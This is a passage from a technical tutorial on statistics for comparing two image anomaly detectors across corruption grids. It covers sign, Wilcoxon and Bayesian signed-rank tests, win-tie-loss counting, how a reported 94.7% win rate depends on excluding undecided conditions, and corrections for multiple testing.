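Demšar's objection about the value of a point is weaker for corruption grids than for the unrelated datasets he had in mind, because the 12 types use the same photographs, classifier and metric. He also accepts averaging over related problems. However, accuracies near 100% compress the differences on some types. The sign-flip test is a reasonable choice if the claim is about the average lead, because it tests the mean without assuming normality. Wilcoxon is better if one extreme type should not dominate the result.

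### Why 40 wins out of 60 isn't stronger evidence

Purview scores higher in 40 of the 60 conditions. A sign test on all 60 gives p = 0.013, compared with 0.039 for a test on the 12 types. The first p value is lower because the test assumes that the five severity levels of each type are independent, so it isn't stronger evidence.

Whether 40 wins are convincing depends on how the conditions are related. If, in the extreme case, the five levels of a type always had the same winner, 40 wins would mean that Purview had won eight types and lost four. Eight wins in 12 independent comparisons give a p value of 0.39. The levels in the real grid do not agree that closely, so 0.39 is too pessimistic.

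A researcher could also lower the naive p value by adding intermediate severity levels. With ten levels per type and the same share of wins, Purview would win 80 of 120 conditions, and the p value would drop below 0.001 even though the test included no new types of corruption.

The two sign tests also differ in that one counts individual conditions and the other counts perturbation types by their mean difference. Purview wins three of the five snow conditions but has a slightly negative mean difference on snow, and it loses three of the five haze conditions but has a positive mean difference there. Using each type's median instead of its mean would make snow a win and haze a loss, so Purview would still win ten of the 12 types. The Wilcoxon p value would rise to 0.007.

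### The smallest p value a test can give

With *n* types there are 2ⁿ sign patterns. Even if one detector leads on every type, the observed pattern and its mirror image always count, so no exact two-sided sign, Wilcoxon or sign-flip test can give a p value below

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^{n}}.$$

With one paired difference for each of five perturbation types, the smallest two-sided p-value that an exact sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give is 0.0625. Even if one detector wins by 30 points on all five, the difference can't be significant at the 0.05 level, however many images or severity levels the experimenter used.

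| Types | Smallest possible p value | Wins the sign test needs for p < 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.0625 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 12 |
| 19 | 0.000004 | 15 |

Researchers who test at a stricter significance level, perhaps because they are making several comparisons, need at least eight perturbation types to reach 0.01 and at least 11 to reach 0.001. They need more if the test drops types with a difference of exactly zero, as happened to Ahmadian.

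A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value, to 0.031 with five perturbation types. The one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would have treated a large loss the same as no difference.

The t-test has no such minimum. If detector A led by 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points on five perturbation types, the t-test would give a p value of about 0.00001, while the other tests would give 0.0625. The difference comes entirely from the t-test's assumption that the leads are normally distributed, which nobody can check with five numbers. Testing a sixth type, if feasible, is better than relying on that assumption.

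### What the Wilcoxon test can miss

Because the Wilcoxon test uses ranks, it can favour the detector with the worse mean. Suppose detector A leads by about 1 point on 11 types and trails by 20 on the twelfth. The loss has the highest rank, 12, but the gains have ranks 1 to 11, which add up to 66. The p value is 0.034 in favour of A, even though A's mean difference is −0.75 points.

The tests based on means give a very different result, with a p value of 0.68 for the t-test and 1 for the sign-flip test. The sign-flip p value is 1 because the 20-point difference is so large that every other sign pattern gives a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean. When one type affects the mean this much, 12 types are too few to show which detector is better on average.

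Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014) constructed a subtler example in *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process*. About 47% of the differences (A minus B) are spread evenly between 1 and 5 points, and the rest evenly between −12 and 5. Detector A wins 62% of the time and has a median lead of about 1.6 points, but the mean difference is about −0.5, so the median favours A and the mean favours B. The signed-rank comparison favours neither, because the quantity behind the Wilcoxon statistic, the probability that two random differences have a positive sum, is exactly one half. The test's usual interpretation doesn't hold here because the differences aren't symmetric.

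The right summary depends on the user. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* that many people would accept a 90% chance of an insubstantial loss for a 10% chance of a major gain. They mainly criticize the mean rank, which ignores the size of a difference, but add that the Wilcoxon test only partly accounts for it. For a safety system, the concern is instead a major loss in a few conditions. A detector that is one point better on most corruptions may be a bad choice if it misses most images with a dirty lens.

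### The Bayesian signed-rank test

None of these tests can show that two detectors are practically the same. With enough perturbation types, they will reject the null hypothesis even when the difference is too small to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) reports simulations in which the true difference between the classifiers was trivial, yet the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis about 25% of the time with 50 datasets.

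In *Time for a Change* (2016), Benavoli, Corani and colleagues urge researchers to give up significance tests. Their co-author Demšar had recommended the Wilcoxon test ten years earlier. They propose choosing a region of practical equivalence (rope), a range of differences too small to matter, and use −1 to +1 percentage points for classification accuracy. The Bayesian signed-rank test then gives the probabilities that A is practically better, that B is practically better, and that the two are practically equivalent.

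The calculation starts with the observed differences *z*₁ … *z*ₙ and adds an artificial one, *z*₀, usually at zero. The artificial difference represents the prior, meaning what the researcher assumes before seeing the data. The computer draws random weights *w*₀ … *w*ₙ that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution in which each real difference counts as one observation and the artificial one as half. Each draw is a guess at how common differences like the observed ones are in the wider population. For a rope from −*r* to *r*, the share of pairs that favour A is

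$$\theta_A=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{z_i+z_j}{2}>r\right].$$

B's share is calculated from pairs whose average lies below −*r*, and the rope's share from pairs whose average lies between the limits. The computer repeats the draw many times (150,000 in *Time for a Change*) and each time records which share is largest. If A's share is largest in 90% of draws, the test gives a 90% probability that A is practically better.

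On the traffic-sign grid with a rope of ±1 point, the calculation is simple enough to do almost by hand. A pair's average lies inside the rope only if both members are snow, exposure or the artificial zero. No pair favours the Mahalanobis detector by more than a point. The rope's share is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{rope}}=(w_0+w_{\text{snow}}+w_{\text{exposure}})^2,$$

which averages about 0.05. It exceeds one half only if the three weights add up to more than 0.71, which happens in about one draw in 12,000. The test gives a probability of about 0.9999 that Purview is practically better. With a rope of ±2 points, the probability is still above 0.99.

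The Bayesian test is more informative when a difference is small or a Wilcoxon test is inconclusive. Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. The Wilcoxon test found a highly significant difference between two versions of a decision tree, but the Bayesian test gave a probability of essentially 1 that they were practically equivalent. For two refinements of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test was inconclusive (p = 0.65), while the Bayesian test gave a 0.956 probability of practical equivalence. *Time for a Change* accepts a probability above 0.95 as enough for a decision, which makes sense if a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making none.

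### Objections to the Bayesian test

The result depends on the rope, and there is no standard way to choose one. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, notes that *Time for a Change* doesn't justify its 1% limit, and says he knows of no proposed limit for AUROC. He also objects that the same gap means different things at different accuracies. Going from 79% to 80% removes about a twentieth of the errors, while going from 98% to 99% removes half.

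It is easy to set the wrong rope in software. The R function *bSignedRankTest* sets it to ±0.01 by default, which suits accuracies between 0 and 1. For accuracies in percentage points, that is a hundredth of a point, which is too narrow to have much effect. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) used a rope of ±10 to compare two optimisation algorithms whose results differed by up to 15,000. The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis in that comparison, while the Bayesian test could not rule out equivalence.

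This objection isn't decisive, because the rope is just the smallest difference that matters, which a good experimental plan already sets. A confidence interval can then serve much the same purpose. Purview's interval lies entirely above both ropes, so it supports the same conclusion without a prior. Wainer also mentions frequentist equivalence tests, which can support a claim of practical equivalence but are rare in computing.

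A more serious problem is that the test barely allows for differences beyond those in the data. With the prior's weight at zero, the method becomes the Bayesian bootstrap. The statistician Donald Rubin objected that this gives no probability to any range of values without an observation in it. Adding one artificial difference at zero barely helps. For the traffic-sign grid, the model gives zero probability to a new type on which the Mahalanobis detector leads by more than the 0.98 points seen on exposure. The 0.9999 is therefore far too high as a statement about unseen corruptions. It also isn't the probability that Purview will lead on the next type.

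The overconfidence is worse with few perturbation types. Suppose Purview had led by more than 2 points on each of five types. The Bayesian test with a rope of ±1 would give a 0.999 probability that Purview is practically better, while the Wilcoxon test could not go below p = 0.0625. If the prior's artificial difference were a huge loss for Purview instead of zero, the probability would fall to 0.93, so the choice of prior would decide whether the result passed the 0.95 threshold.

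Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues had already suggested a safeguard against this by calculating the probability under the most and least favourable artificial differences and withholding judgment if the decision changes. They tested this by repeatedly drawing 15 datasets from 70 and comparing two classifiers. In one comparison, the decision depended on the artificial difference in 14% of draws. The Wilcoxon test's replicability (the chance that two experiments reach the same decision) was only 0.50 in those draws, compared with 0.88 in the others. The safeguard has little effect on the 12 traffic-sign types, because the probability stays above 0.99 even if the artificial difference is a huge loss for Purview.

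The Bayesian signed-rank test also ignores how precisely the experiment measured each difference. Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model that uses the result of every cross-validation fold and accounts for the overlap between training sets. The choice can change the conclusion. In one comparison, the signed-rank test gave a 0.91 probability that the first classifier was practically better, while the hierarchical model gave 0.46, with 0.51 for practical equivalence. Lee and colleagues published only averages over the folds, so readers can't fit the hierarchical model to the traffic-sign grid from the paper alone.

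## Count wins, ties and losses

Detector A wins a condition if it scores higher than detector B, loses if it scores lower, and ties if the scores are equal. On the traffic-sign grid, Purview has 40 wins, no ties and 20 losses against the Mahalanobis detector. If a tie is worth half a win, the win rate over *C* conditions with paired differences *d* is

$$W=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\mathbb{1}[d_c>0]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[d_c=0]\right).$$

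Purview's win rate is 40/60, or 66.7%, the probability that it scores higher in a condition picked at random from the grid. AUROC is also a win rate, but of anomalies against normal inputs.

The win rate measures how often a detector leads, not by how much. Purview's wins average 10.9 points and its losses 2.8. If those averages were swapped, it would trail by 1.7 points on average, but its win rate would still be 66.7%. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, therefore reports each win rate beside the average reduction in error.

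Counting wins makes the most sense when the scores have no common scale. Wainer gives the example of an error of $30,000 in predicting house prices and 3.3 in predicting wine quality. Averaging those two errors isn't useful, but we can still tell which of two methods did better on each task. A count is also the right summary when only the order matters, as in a competition.

### The denominator behind 94.7%

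Lee and colleagues counted only the conditions in which their test found a significant difference. On CIFAR-10-C, Purview won all 95 conditions. On the traffic signs, it won 30 and lost 7, and the other 23 showed no significant difference. Leaving out those 23 and pooling the two datasets gives the reported win rate of 94.7% (125 of 132). Including them lowers it to 80.6% (125 of 155), and the rate for the traffic signs alone is 50% (30 of 60).

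| What counts as a win | Conditions included | Wins | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Significant lead | Decided, both datasets | 125 of 132 | 94.7% |
| Significant lead | All, both datasets | 125 of 155 | 80.6% |
| Significant lead | Decided, traffic signs only | 30 of 37 | 81.1% |
| Significant lead | All, traffic signs only | 30 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Any lead | All, both datasets | 135 of 155 | 87.1% |
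| Any lead | All, traffic signs only | 40 of 60 | 66.7% |

Leaving out the undecided conditions improves Purview's ratio of wins to losses. Purview scored higher in 40 traffic-sign conditions, and 30 of those leads were significant. The other 10 wins were undecided, as were 13 of its losses, so leaving them out removes a quarter of its wins but almost two thirds of its losses.

The same thing happens when Lee and colleagues average over severity levels. They report that Purview won 100% of the significant comparisons, which cover 29 of the 31 perturbation types in the two datasets. They left out the other two, exposure and snow, as undecided, and these are the only types on which Purview has the lower average.

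Pooling the datasets also gives more weight to CIFAR-10-C, the easier one for Purview, which supplies 95 of the 155 conditions and 72% of the decided ones. It has that much weight only because it was designed with 19 perturbation types and the traffic-sign grid with 12. If the two datasets had equal weight, the 94.7% would fall to 90.5% and the 80.6% to 75%. Adding a third easy dataset would raise the pooled figure again without Purview getting any better, so it is safer to report each dataset separately.

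Dropping undecided results need not mislead readers if they can see how many there were. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares AI agents on scientific tasks, excludes ties from its win rates but gives the number of decisive comparisons where it matters. Lee and colleagues also give all the counts needed to calculate the other percentages, although their closing summary uses only the most favourable one.

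### The count at each severity level

The 40 wins are spread unevenly across the five severity levels. In the last column of the table, a lead of 2 points or less counts as a tie.

| Severity level | Wins–losses | Mean lead | Median lead | Wins–ties–losses, 2-point margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8–4 | +7.1 | +8.6 | 8–0–4 |
| 2 | 10–2 | +6.3 | +6.1 | 9–1–2 |
| 3 | 9–3 | +6.9 | +3.1 | 7–4–1 |
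| 4 | 8–4 | +7.4 | +4.5 | 6–4–2 |
| 5 | 5–7 | +3.8 | −0.4 | 4–6–2 |

At level 5, Purview wins five conditions by an average of 11.9 points and loses seven by an average of 2.1, so it leads by 3.8 points on average despite losing more often.

The losses are small mainly because strong corruption is easy to detect. In all seven losses, the Mahalanobis detector scores at least 90% and Purview at least 88%, so the two scores can't differ by much. Four of the five wins come from corruptions on which the Mahalanobis detector still scores below 81%, including the largest win, a 28.2-point lead on codec errors.

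A ceiling on the scores can also determine which detector wins. The Mahalanobis detector scores 100% in six of the 60 conditions, three of them at level 5, and Purview loses all six by an average of 0.7 points. These six make up almost a third of Purview's losses.

With only 12 perturbation types, the level 5 results don't establish whether the Mahalanobis detector or Purview is better on severe corruption. A sign test on the seven losses and five wins gives p = 0.77, and the 95% interval for the mean lead runs from −2.3 to 9.8 points.

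*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) reports a similar case. It tests anomaly detectors for tabular data that use a set of reference examples, and varies the share of anomalies in that set from 0 to 20%. One version of TACTIC beats isolation forest, a standard detector, at only two of the five contamination levels, but its mean AUROC is 1.0 point higher because it leads by 8.1 points when the reference set contains no anomalies.

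### Which users need the count and which need the mean

If a company's cameras encounter all 12 corruptions equally often at level 5, and half its images are clean, using Purview would result in about 3.8 fewer errors per 100 images. That figure already includes the seven small losses, so the company should base its choice on the mean.

The mean is less useful to a company whose cameras encounter the corruptions in different proportions from the grid. Without codec errors, Purview's average lead at level 5 falls to 1.5 points, with four wins and seven losses. With them, it has five wins, seven losses and a mean lead of 3.8 points, which indicates that a few conditions produce most of the lead. Exposing this pattern is probably the best reason to report win counts when every condition in a grid uses the same metric.

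Neither summary helps a user much if they already know which corruption to expect. The row for that corruption is more useful. On the heaviest snow, for example, the Mahalanobis detector makes errors on 0.7% of images and Purview on 8.2%, about 12 times as many.

### The objection to counting only significant wins

Many researchers count a win only if the difference is statistically significant within that condition. Their usual reason is that some wins are due to chance and shouldn't count. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar surveyed papers from a leading machine learning conference from 1999 to 2003. Each year, between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers used such counts.

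Demšar replies that a significance test cannot separate chance differences from real ones. He imagines comparing algorithms A and B on 1,000 datasets, with A ahead on every one but never significantly. Chance could easily explain any one of those leads, but not all 1,000. Counting only significant wins would give a score of 0–0 and discard that evidence.

His example depends on the 1,000 experiments being independent. Consistent small leads are weaker evidence on the traffic-sign grid, where they could all come from luck in training the one shared classifier. Counting only significant wins doesn't solve this, because the tests in all 60 conditions use that classifier too.

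Medical researchers have had the same argument about counting trials. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, accept counts based on the direction of each result but call counts based on significance "unacceptable". *Synthesis methods other than meta-analysis were commonly used* found that counting by significance was nevertheless more common. Of the 100 reviews it examined, 54 counted results in some way, 36 of them by significance and three by direction. The other 15 did not make their method clear.

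McKenzie and Brennan mainly object that a small study can miss a real effect, and the count then records the study as showing no benefit. They cite Hedges and Vevea's finding that the method's power falls towards zero as the number of studies grows, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

Suppose detector A is slightly better in every condition, the conditions are independent, and each test has 30% power. A researcher declares A better if it wins significantly in more than half of the conditions. This happens about 4% of the time with 12 conditions and less than 0.1% of the time with 60, because the share of significant wins gets closer to 30% as conditions are added. Counting wins by direction, whether or not they are significant, works far better. A would be ahead in about 92% of conditions, and a sign test on only 12 of them would detect its advantage about 94%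 of the time.

### Does the filter remove noise?

For a single condition, a significance test produces fewer false winners than a raw count. If two detectors are equally good, a raw count still produces a winner almost every time, while a test at the 0.05 level does so one time in 20. In the example with 30% power, about 8% of raw results favour the wrong detector, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the significant results.

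The filter removes small real differences as well as chance ones. Suppose A leads by 10 points in 20 conditions and trails by 2 points in the other 40, and the tests detect every 10-point difference but no 2-point difference. A then has 20 significant wins and no significant losses, even though it is worse in two thirds of the conditions. This happened to a lesser degree on the traffic-sign grid, where 30 of Purview's 40 wins were significant but only 7 of its 20 losses were. Purview's 81% share of decided conditions therefore depends on both how often it leads and how large its leads are.

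The count also depends on the noise in each condition. With 3,334 clean and 3,334 corrupted images, all independent, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of 0.61 points from the choice of images, while an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of only 0.12 points. So a one-point lead between two nearly perfect detectors can be significant when a larger lead between two poor ones isn't. Testing more images would turn undecided conditions into wins or losses even if the detectors stayed the same.

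Some papers report only significant wins. *Classy Ensemble* (2023) reports that a new way of combining classifiers significantly beat the best single classifier on 45 of 153 datasets. The count doesn't show whether it was slightly better, equal or much worse on the other 108. Some significant wins may also be false positives, since 100 tests of equally good detectors would produce about five significant results at the 5% level. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, reject such counts for that reason and instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the number of real wins.

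Wainer proposes a milder filter, which counts a tie whenever the average lead is no more than 0.4 times the standard deviation of the lead across cross-validation folds. On one dataset, two classifiers had accuracies of 0.525 and 0.524, but each was ahead in two of the four folds by about 0.02, so calling the result a win for the first seems wrong. The corrected t-test that Lee and colleagues used requires a lead of 1.34 times that standard deviation for a win, so the 3.20-point lead in the earlier rain example would be a win under Wainer's rule but undecided under theirs.

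*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) uses another rule of this kind. One model outperforms another on a task only if its mean score minus its own standard deviation is higher than the other model's mean score. The rule ignores the other model's standard deviation, so the same lead can count as a win for a model with consistent scores but a tie for one whose scores vary more.

One advantage of both rules over a significance filter is that extra training runs don't steadily reduce the lead needed for a win, because a standard deviation, unlike a standard error, does not shrink as runs accumulate. But the lead needed still depends on how noisy the experiment is, while the user needs to know whether the lead is large enough to matter.

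### Ties and small leads

Requiring a fixed minimum difference for a win answers the user's question more directly. The example plan for repeating the traffic-sign comparison set the smallest difference that matters at 2 points, so a win can mean a lead of at least 2 points.

The next table applies several margins to the traffic-sign grid, with the significance filter for comparison.

| Lead needed for a win | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
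|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 40 | 0 | 20 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| More than 1 point | 37 | 9 | 14 | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| More than 2 points | 34 | 15 | 11 | 75.6% | 69.2% |
| More than 5 points | 29 | 27 | 4 | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Statistically significant | 30 | 23 | 7 | 81.1% | 69.2% |

Depending on the rule for calling a tie, the win rate ranges from 67% to 88% when ties are left out, but only from 67% to 71% when each tie counts as half a win. Counting ties as half is therefore a good default, because it leaves the researcher little to gain from choosing a convenient margin.

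The margin also changes which detector leads at level 5. The Mahalanobis detector is ahead 7–5 if any lead counts as a win, but Purview is ahead 4–2 with six ties if a win requires a 2-point margin. Five of Purview's seven losses become ties under that margin.

McKenzie and Brennan would object to any such margin, because they want reviewers to count only the direction of each effect. Rules based on size, they argue, are often subjective and vary between reviews. That is a good reason to fix the margin before seeing the results and to publish the count without a margin as well. But their advice is aimed at trials that measure outcomes on different scales, whereas two points of detection accuracy mean the same number of extra errors throughout the grid.

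Exact ties also need a rule. *ChorusTIC* (2026), which compares time series classifiers, counts wins from unrounded accuracies and records a tie only when two are exactly equal. Researchers who have only a published table should say how many decimals it gives.

For the sign test, Demšar recommends splitting ties evenly between the two methods and ignoring one if their number is odd, reasoning that ties support the null hypothesis. *ECA-BLS* (2026) follows this rule with 26 datasets and requires 18 wins for significance. Splitting ties instead of dropping them can change whether a result is significant. With nine wins, 17 ties and no losses, splitting the ties gives 17 wins out of 25 (p = 0.11), while dropping them gives nine wins out of nine (p = 0.004).

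The two p values differ because splitting treats the ties as coin tosses that happened to come out even. Real ties add no such randomness, so splitting them makes the p value too large. It is better to drop ties when calculating the p value and to count each as half a win in the win rate. A reader who sees "9–17–0" can then tell that the difference is probably real but appeared in only 9 of 26 comparisons.

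Wainer also splits ties evenly between the two sides, but rounds each side's share up to a whole number. A record of no wins, three ties and 17 losses on 20 datasets then becomes two wins and 19 losses, which adds up to 21 results. Without rounding, the record is 1.5 wins and 18.5 losses, and the total stays at 20.

### Report the full record with an interval

A complete report gives the wins, ties and losses, the margin, the mean difference and an interval for the win rate. Each cell in the comparison tables of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues gives the mean difference, the three counts and a Wilcoxon p value. In one table of time series classifiers, ROCKET has 58 wins, 7 ties and 43 losses against InceptionTime, and leads by 0.41 points on average (p = 0.15). H-InceptionTime has 51 wins, 21 ties and 36 losses against InceptionTime, and leads by 0.33 points (p = 0.049). ROCKET has more wins and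 a larger average lead, but the evidence for its advantage is weaker, and a reader could not see this from any one of these figures alone.

The interval should treat each perturbation type as one observation. For the traffic-sign grid, this means calculating a win rate over the five levels of each type and applying the t interval from earlier to the 12 rates. With a 2-point margin and ties counted as half a win, the mean win rate is 69%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 80%. With no margin, it is 67%, and the interval is 52% to 81%.

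Treating the 60 conditions as independent would give a range of 54% to 77% in the second case, only a little narrower. Grouping by type makes less difference here than it did for the mean lead, because Purview often wins at some severity levels of a type and loses at others.

Several recent benchmarks resample whole units for the same reason. *K-Bench* resamples tasks, not the separate verdicts of its three judges, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps repeated attempts at a task together. *CalArena* (2026), which compares ways of correcting a classifier's confidence, resamples datasets when a benchmark has enough of them and single experiments when it doesn't. That fallback would be risky on a corruption grid, where the single experiments are related severity levels. Shchur and colleagues avoid much of the problem at the design stage by not reusing a dataset with several forecast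 lengths, because the resulting tasks would be correlated and add little information.

The t interval and the bootstrap both fail when one detector wins every comparison. Purview's win rate on CIFAR-10-C is 100% for all 19 types, so both methods give an interval of zero width. An exact binomial interval still works if it counts types instead of conditions. For 19 wins out of 19, it runs from 82% to 100%, while treating the 95 conditions as independent would give 96% to 100%. Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow, since some of the 19 types are closely related.

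## Correct for testing many conditions

Lee and colleagues ran 155 significance tests at the 0.05 level, 95 on CIFAR-10-C and 60 on the traffic signs, and describe no correction for multiple testing. If the two detectors were equally good in every condition, the study would still produce 155 × 0.05 = 7.75 false positives on average. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁵, or 99.96%. Correlation between conditions doesn't change this average, but it tends to make false positives occur together.

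Chance could explain only a few of the study's 132 significant results. In the traffic-sign grid, 23 conditions were undecided. A true null hypothesis stays undecided 95% of the time, so the grid probably contains at most about 24 true nulls, which would produce about 1.2 false positives. The calculation doesn't show which wins are false. One or two errors would hardly affect Purview's 30 significant wins, but they could be a noticeable share of the Mahalanobis detector's seven.

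### Which questions need a correction

Researchers need a correction when they run many tests and make a separate claim about each significant result. "Purview is better on rain at level 1, on codec errors at level 2, and so on" is a list of claims, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of tests. "Purview is better in at least one condition" also needs a correction, because it relies on the most favourable of 60 results.

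A single planned test needs no correction, however many conditions go into it. The t-test on the 12 type averages is one test, and so is a test on heavy snow alone if the researcher chose that condition before seeing the results.

The claim that a detector is better in every condition doesn't need a correction either. Suppose the detectors were equally good in one of the 95 CIFAR-10-C conditions. A researcher would make the false claim only if all 95 tests showed significant wins, including the test for that condition, and the chance of this is at most 5%. Purview won all 95 significantly, so the claim holds at the 0.05 level. However, all the tests used the same trained classifier, so they don't rule out luck in its training.

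### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The stricter corrections control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set, or family, of tests. For *m* tests and a significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p value is at most 0.05/*m*. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05 because the probability of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the probabilities of each false rejection, which is at most *m* × 0.05/*m* = 0.05.

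Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses:

1. Sort the p values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), the next with 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p value above its threshold. Reject the hypotheses before it, and no others.

The thresholds can loosen because each rejection leaves fewer hypotheses that could still be true.

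The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections:

1. Sort the p values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
3. Find the largest p value that is at or below its threshold. Reject its hypothesis and all those with smaller p values, even any that missed their own thresholds.

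Suppose one-sided tests of whether detector A beats detector B in eight conditions give the following p values.

| Rank | p value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
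| 5 | 0.029 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without a correction, A wins seven conditions. Bonferroni leaves two wins. Holm leaves three, because it stops at p = 0.026, which is above its threshold of 0.010. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves six, because it keeps every condition up to the largest p value below its threshold, which is 0.035. The six include the condition with p = 0.026, even though that is slightly above its own threshold of 0.025.

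García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, encourage researchers to report adjusted p values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05 or any other significance level. For Holm's method, the researcher multiplies each p value by the number of hypotheses remaining, and raises the result to the previous adjusted value if it is lower. The third adjusted value in the example is 6 × 0.008 = 0.048 and the fourth is 5 × 0.026 = 0.13. The fifth would be 4 × 0.029 = 0.116, but this is lower than the fourth, so it is raised to 0.13.

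The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds on average over many experiments, so any particular set of six wins could contain no errors or several. This makes the procedure better for screening a long list of conditions for follow-up than for supporting a safety claim about one named condition. On CIFAR-10-C, the procedure keeps all 95 of Purview's wins. The p values are unpublished, but all 95 are below 0.05, and the procedure keeps every win if the largest p value is at most 0.05 × 95/95 = 0.05.

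Some anomaly detectors also use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure internally, running one test per input to decide which inputs to flag, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) describes. The false discovery rate is then the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms, and controlling it does not correct a comparison of two detectors for testing many conditions.

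When three or more detectors are compared, the thresholds can be looser because the null hypotheses are logically linked. If A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at least one other null hypothesis must be false. With three detectors, Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, while those of Shaffer's procedure, which uses this logic, are 0.017, 0.05 and 0.05. García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, giving ten pairwise p values. A Bonferroni-type rule rejected four null hypotheses, Holm five, Shaffer six and the more laborious Bergmann-Hommel procedure eight. This logic doesn't help when two detectors are compared in many conditions, because a difference under rain implies nothing about whether they differ under snow.

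### When conditions are correlated

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, such as one-sided tests whose statistics are normally distributed with no negative correlations. In a corruption grid, the shared images and classifier probably make most of the chance errors positively correlated, but a table of averages can't confirm this. The earlier correlation of −0.59 between Purview's leads at levels 1 and 5 doesn't show whether Benjamini-Hochberg is valid here, because it describes how the leads vary across corruption types, and validity depends on how chance errors vary together across repeats of the experiment.

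The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence. It follows the same steps as Benjamini-Hochberg but divides every threshold by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m,$$

which is 2.72 for eight tests and 4.68 for 60. The first three thresholds in the example become 0.0023, 0.0046 and 0.0069, and only two wins remain. Holm kept three. Since the false discovery rate is never higher than the family-wise error rate, Holm controls both under any dependence, and Benjamini-Yekutieli is worth using only when a researcher expects many small p values.

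The Šidák correction tests each of *m* hypotheses at 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*). For 60 tests this is 0.00085, barely higher than Bonferroni's 0.00083. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges that it hasn't established that the Šidák level is valid for its dependent tests. The small gain over Bonferroni doesn't justify the risk of using an invalid level.

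Bonferroni and Holm are valid for correlated tests but often stricter than necessary. If the five severity levels of each type always gave identical results, the 60 tests would amount to 12, yet Bonferroni would still divide by 60. The permutation maximum-statistic method learns the correlation from the data:

1. Calculate a test statistic, such as a paired t, in every condition.
2. For each independent unit, toss a coin. On heads, swap A's and B's results for that unit in all conditions at once.
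3. Recalculate every statistic and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is the threshold for every condition.

Swapping the two detectors' results for a unit in all conditions together preserves the correlation between conditions. If all 60 conditions gave identical results, the threshold would be the same as for a single test. The method assumes that, when the detectors are equally good, swapping them does not change the joint distribution of the results. The units could be source images for a claim about two trained detectors, or separately trained classifiers for a claim about the methods. Cross-validation folds are unsuitable because they share training data.

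The maximum statistic has a large advantage over Bonferroni when there are few units. With ten separately trained classifiers, a sign-flip test in one condition can't give a two-sided p value below 0.002. Bonferroni would multiply that by 60, to 0.12, so no condition could be significant. With the maximum statistic, the smallest possible adjusted p value remains 0.002. The method requires results for each unit, which published tables rarely contain.

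A researcher can also correct confidence intervals instead of p values. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* applies a Bonferroni-type argument to comparisons over groups such as the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types. With *L* intervals, a total error probability of *δ* and *n* as the effective number of observations behind an interval, the half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

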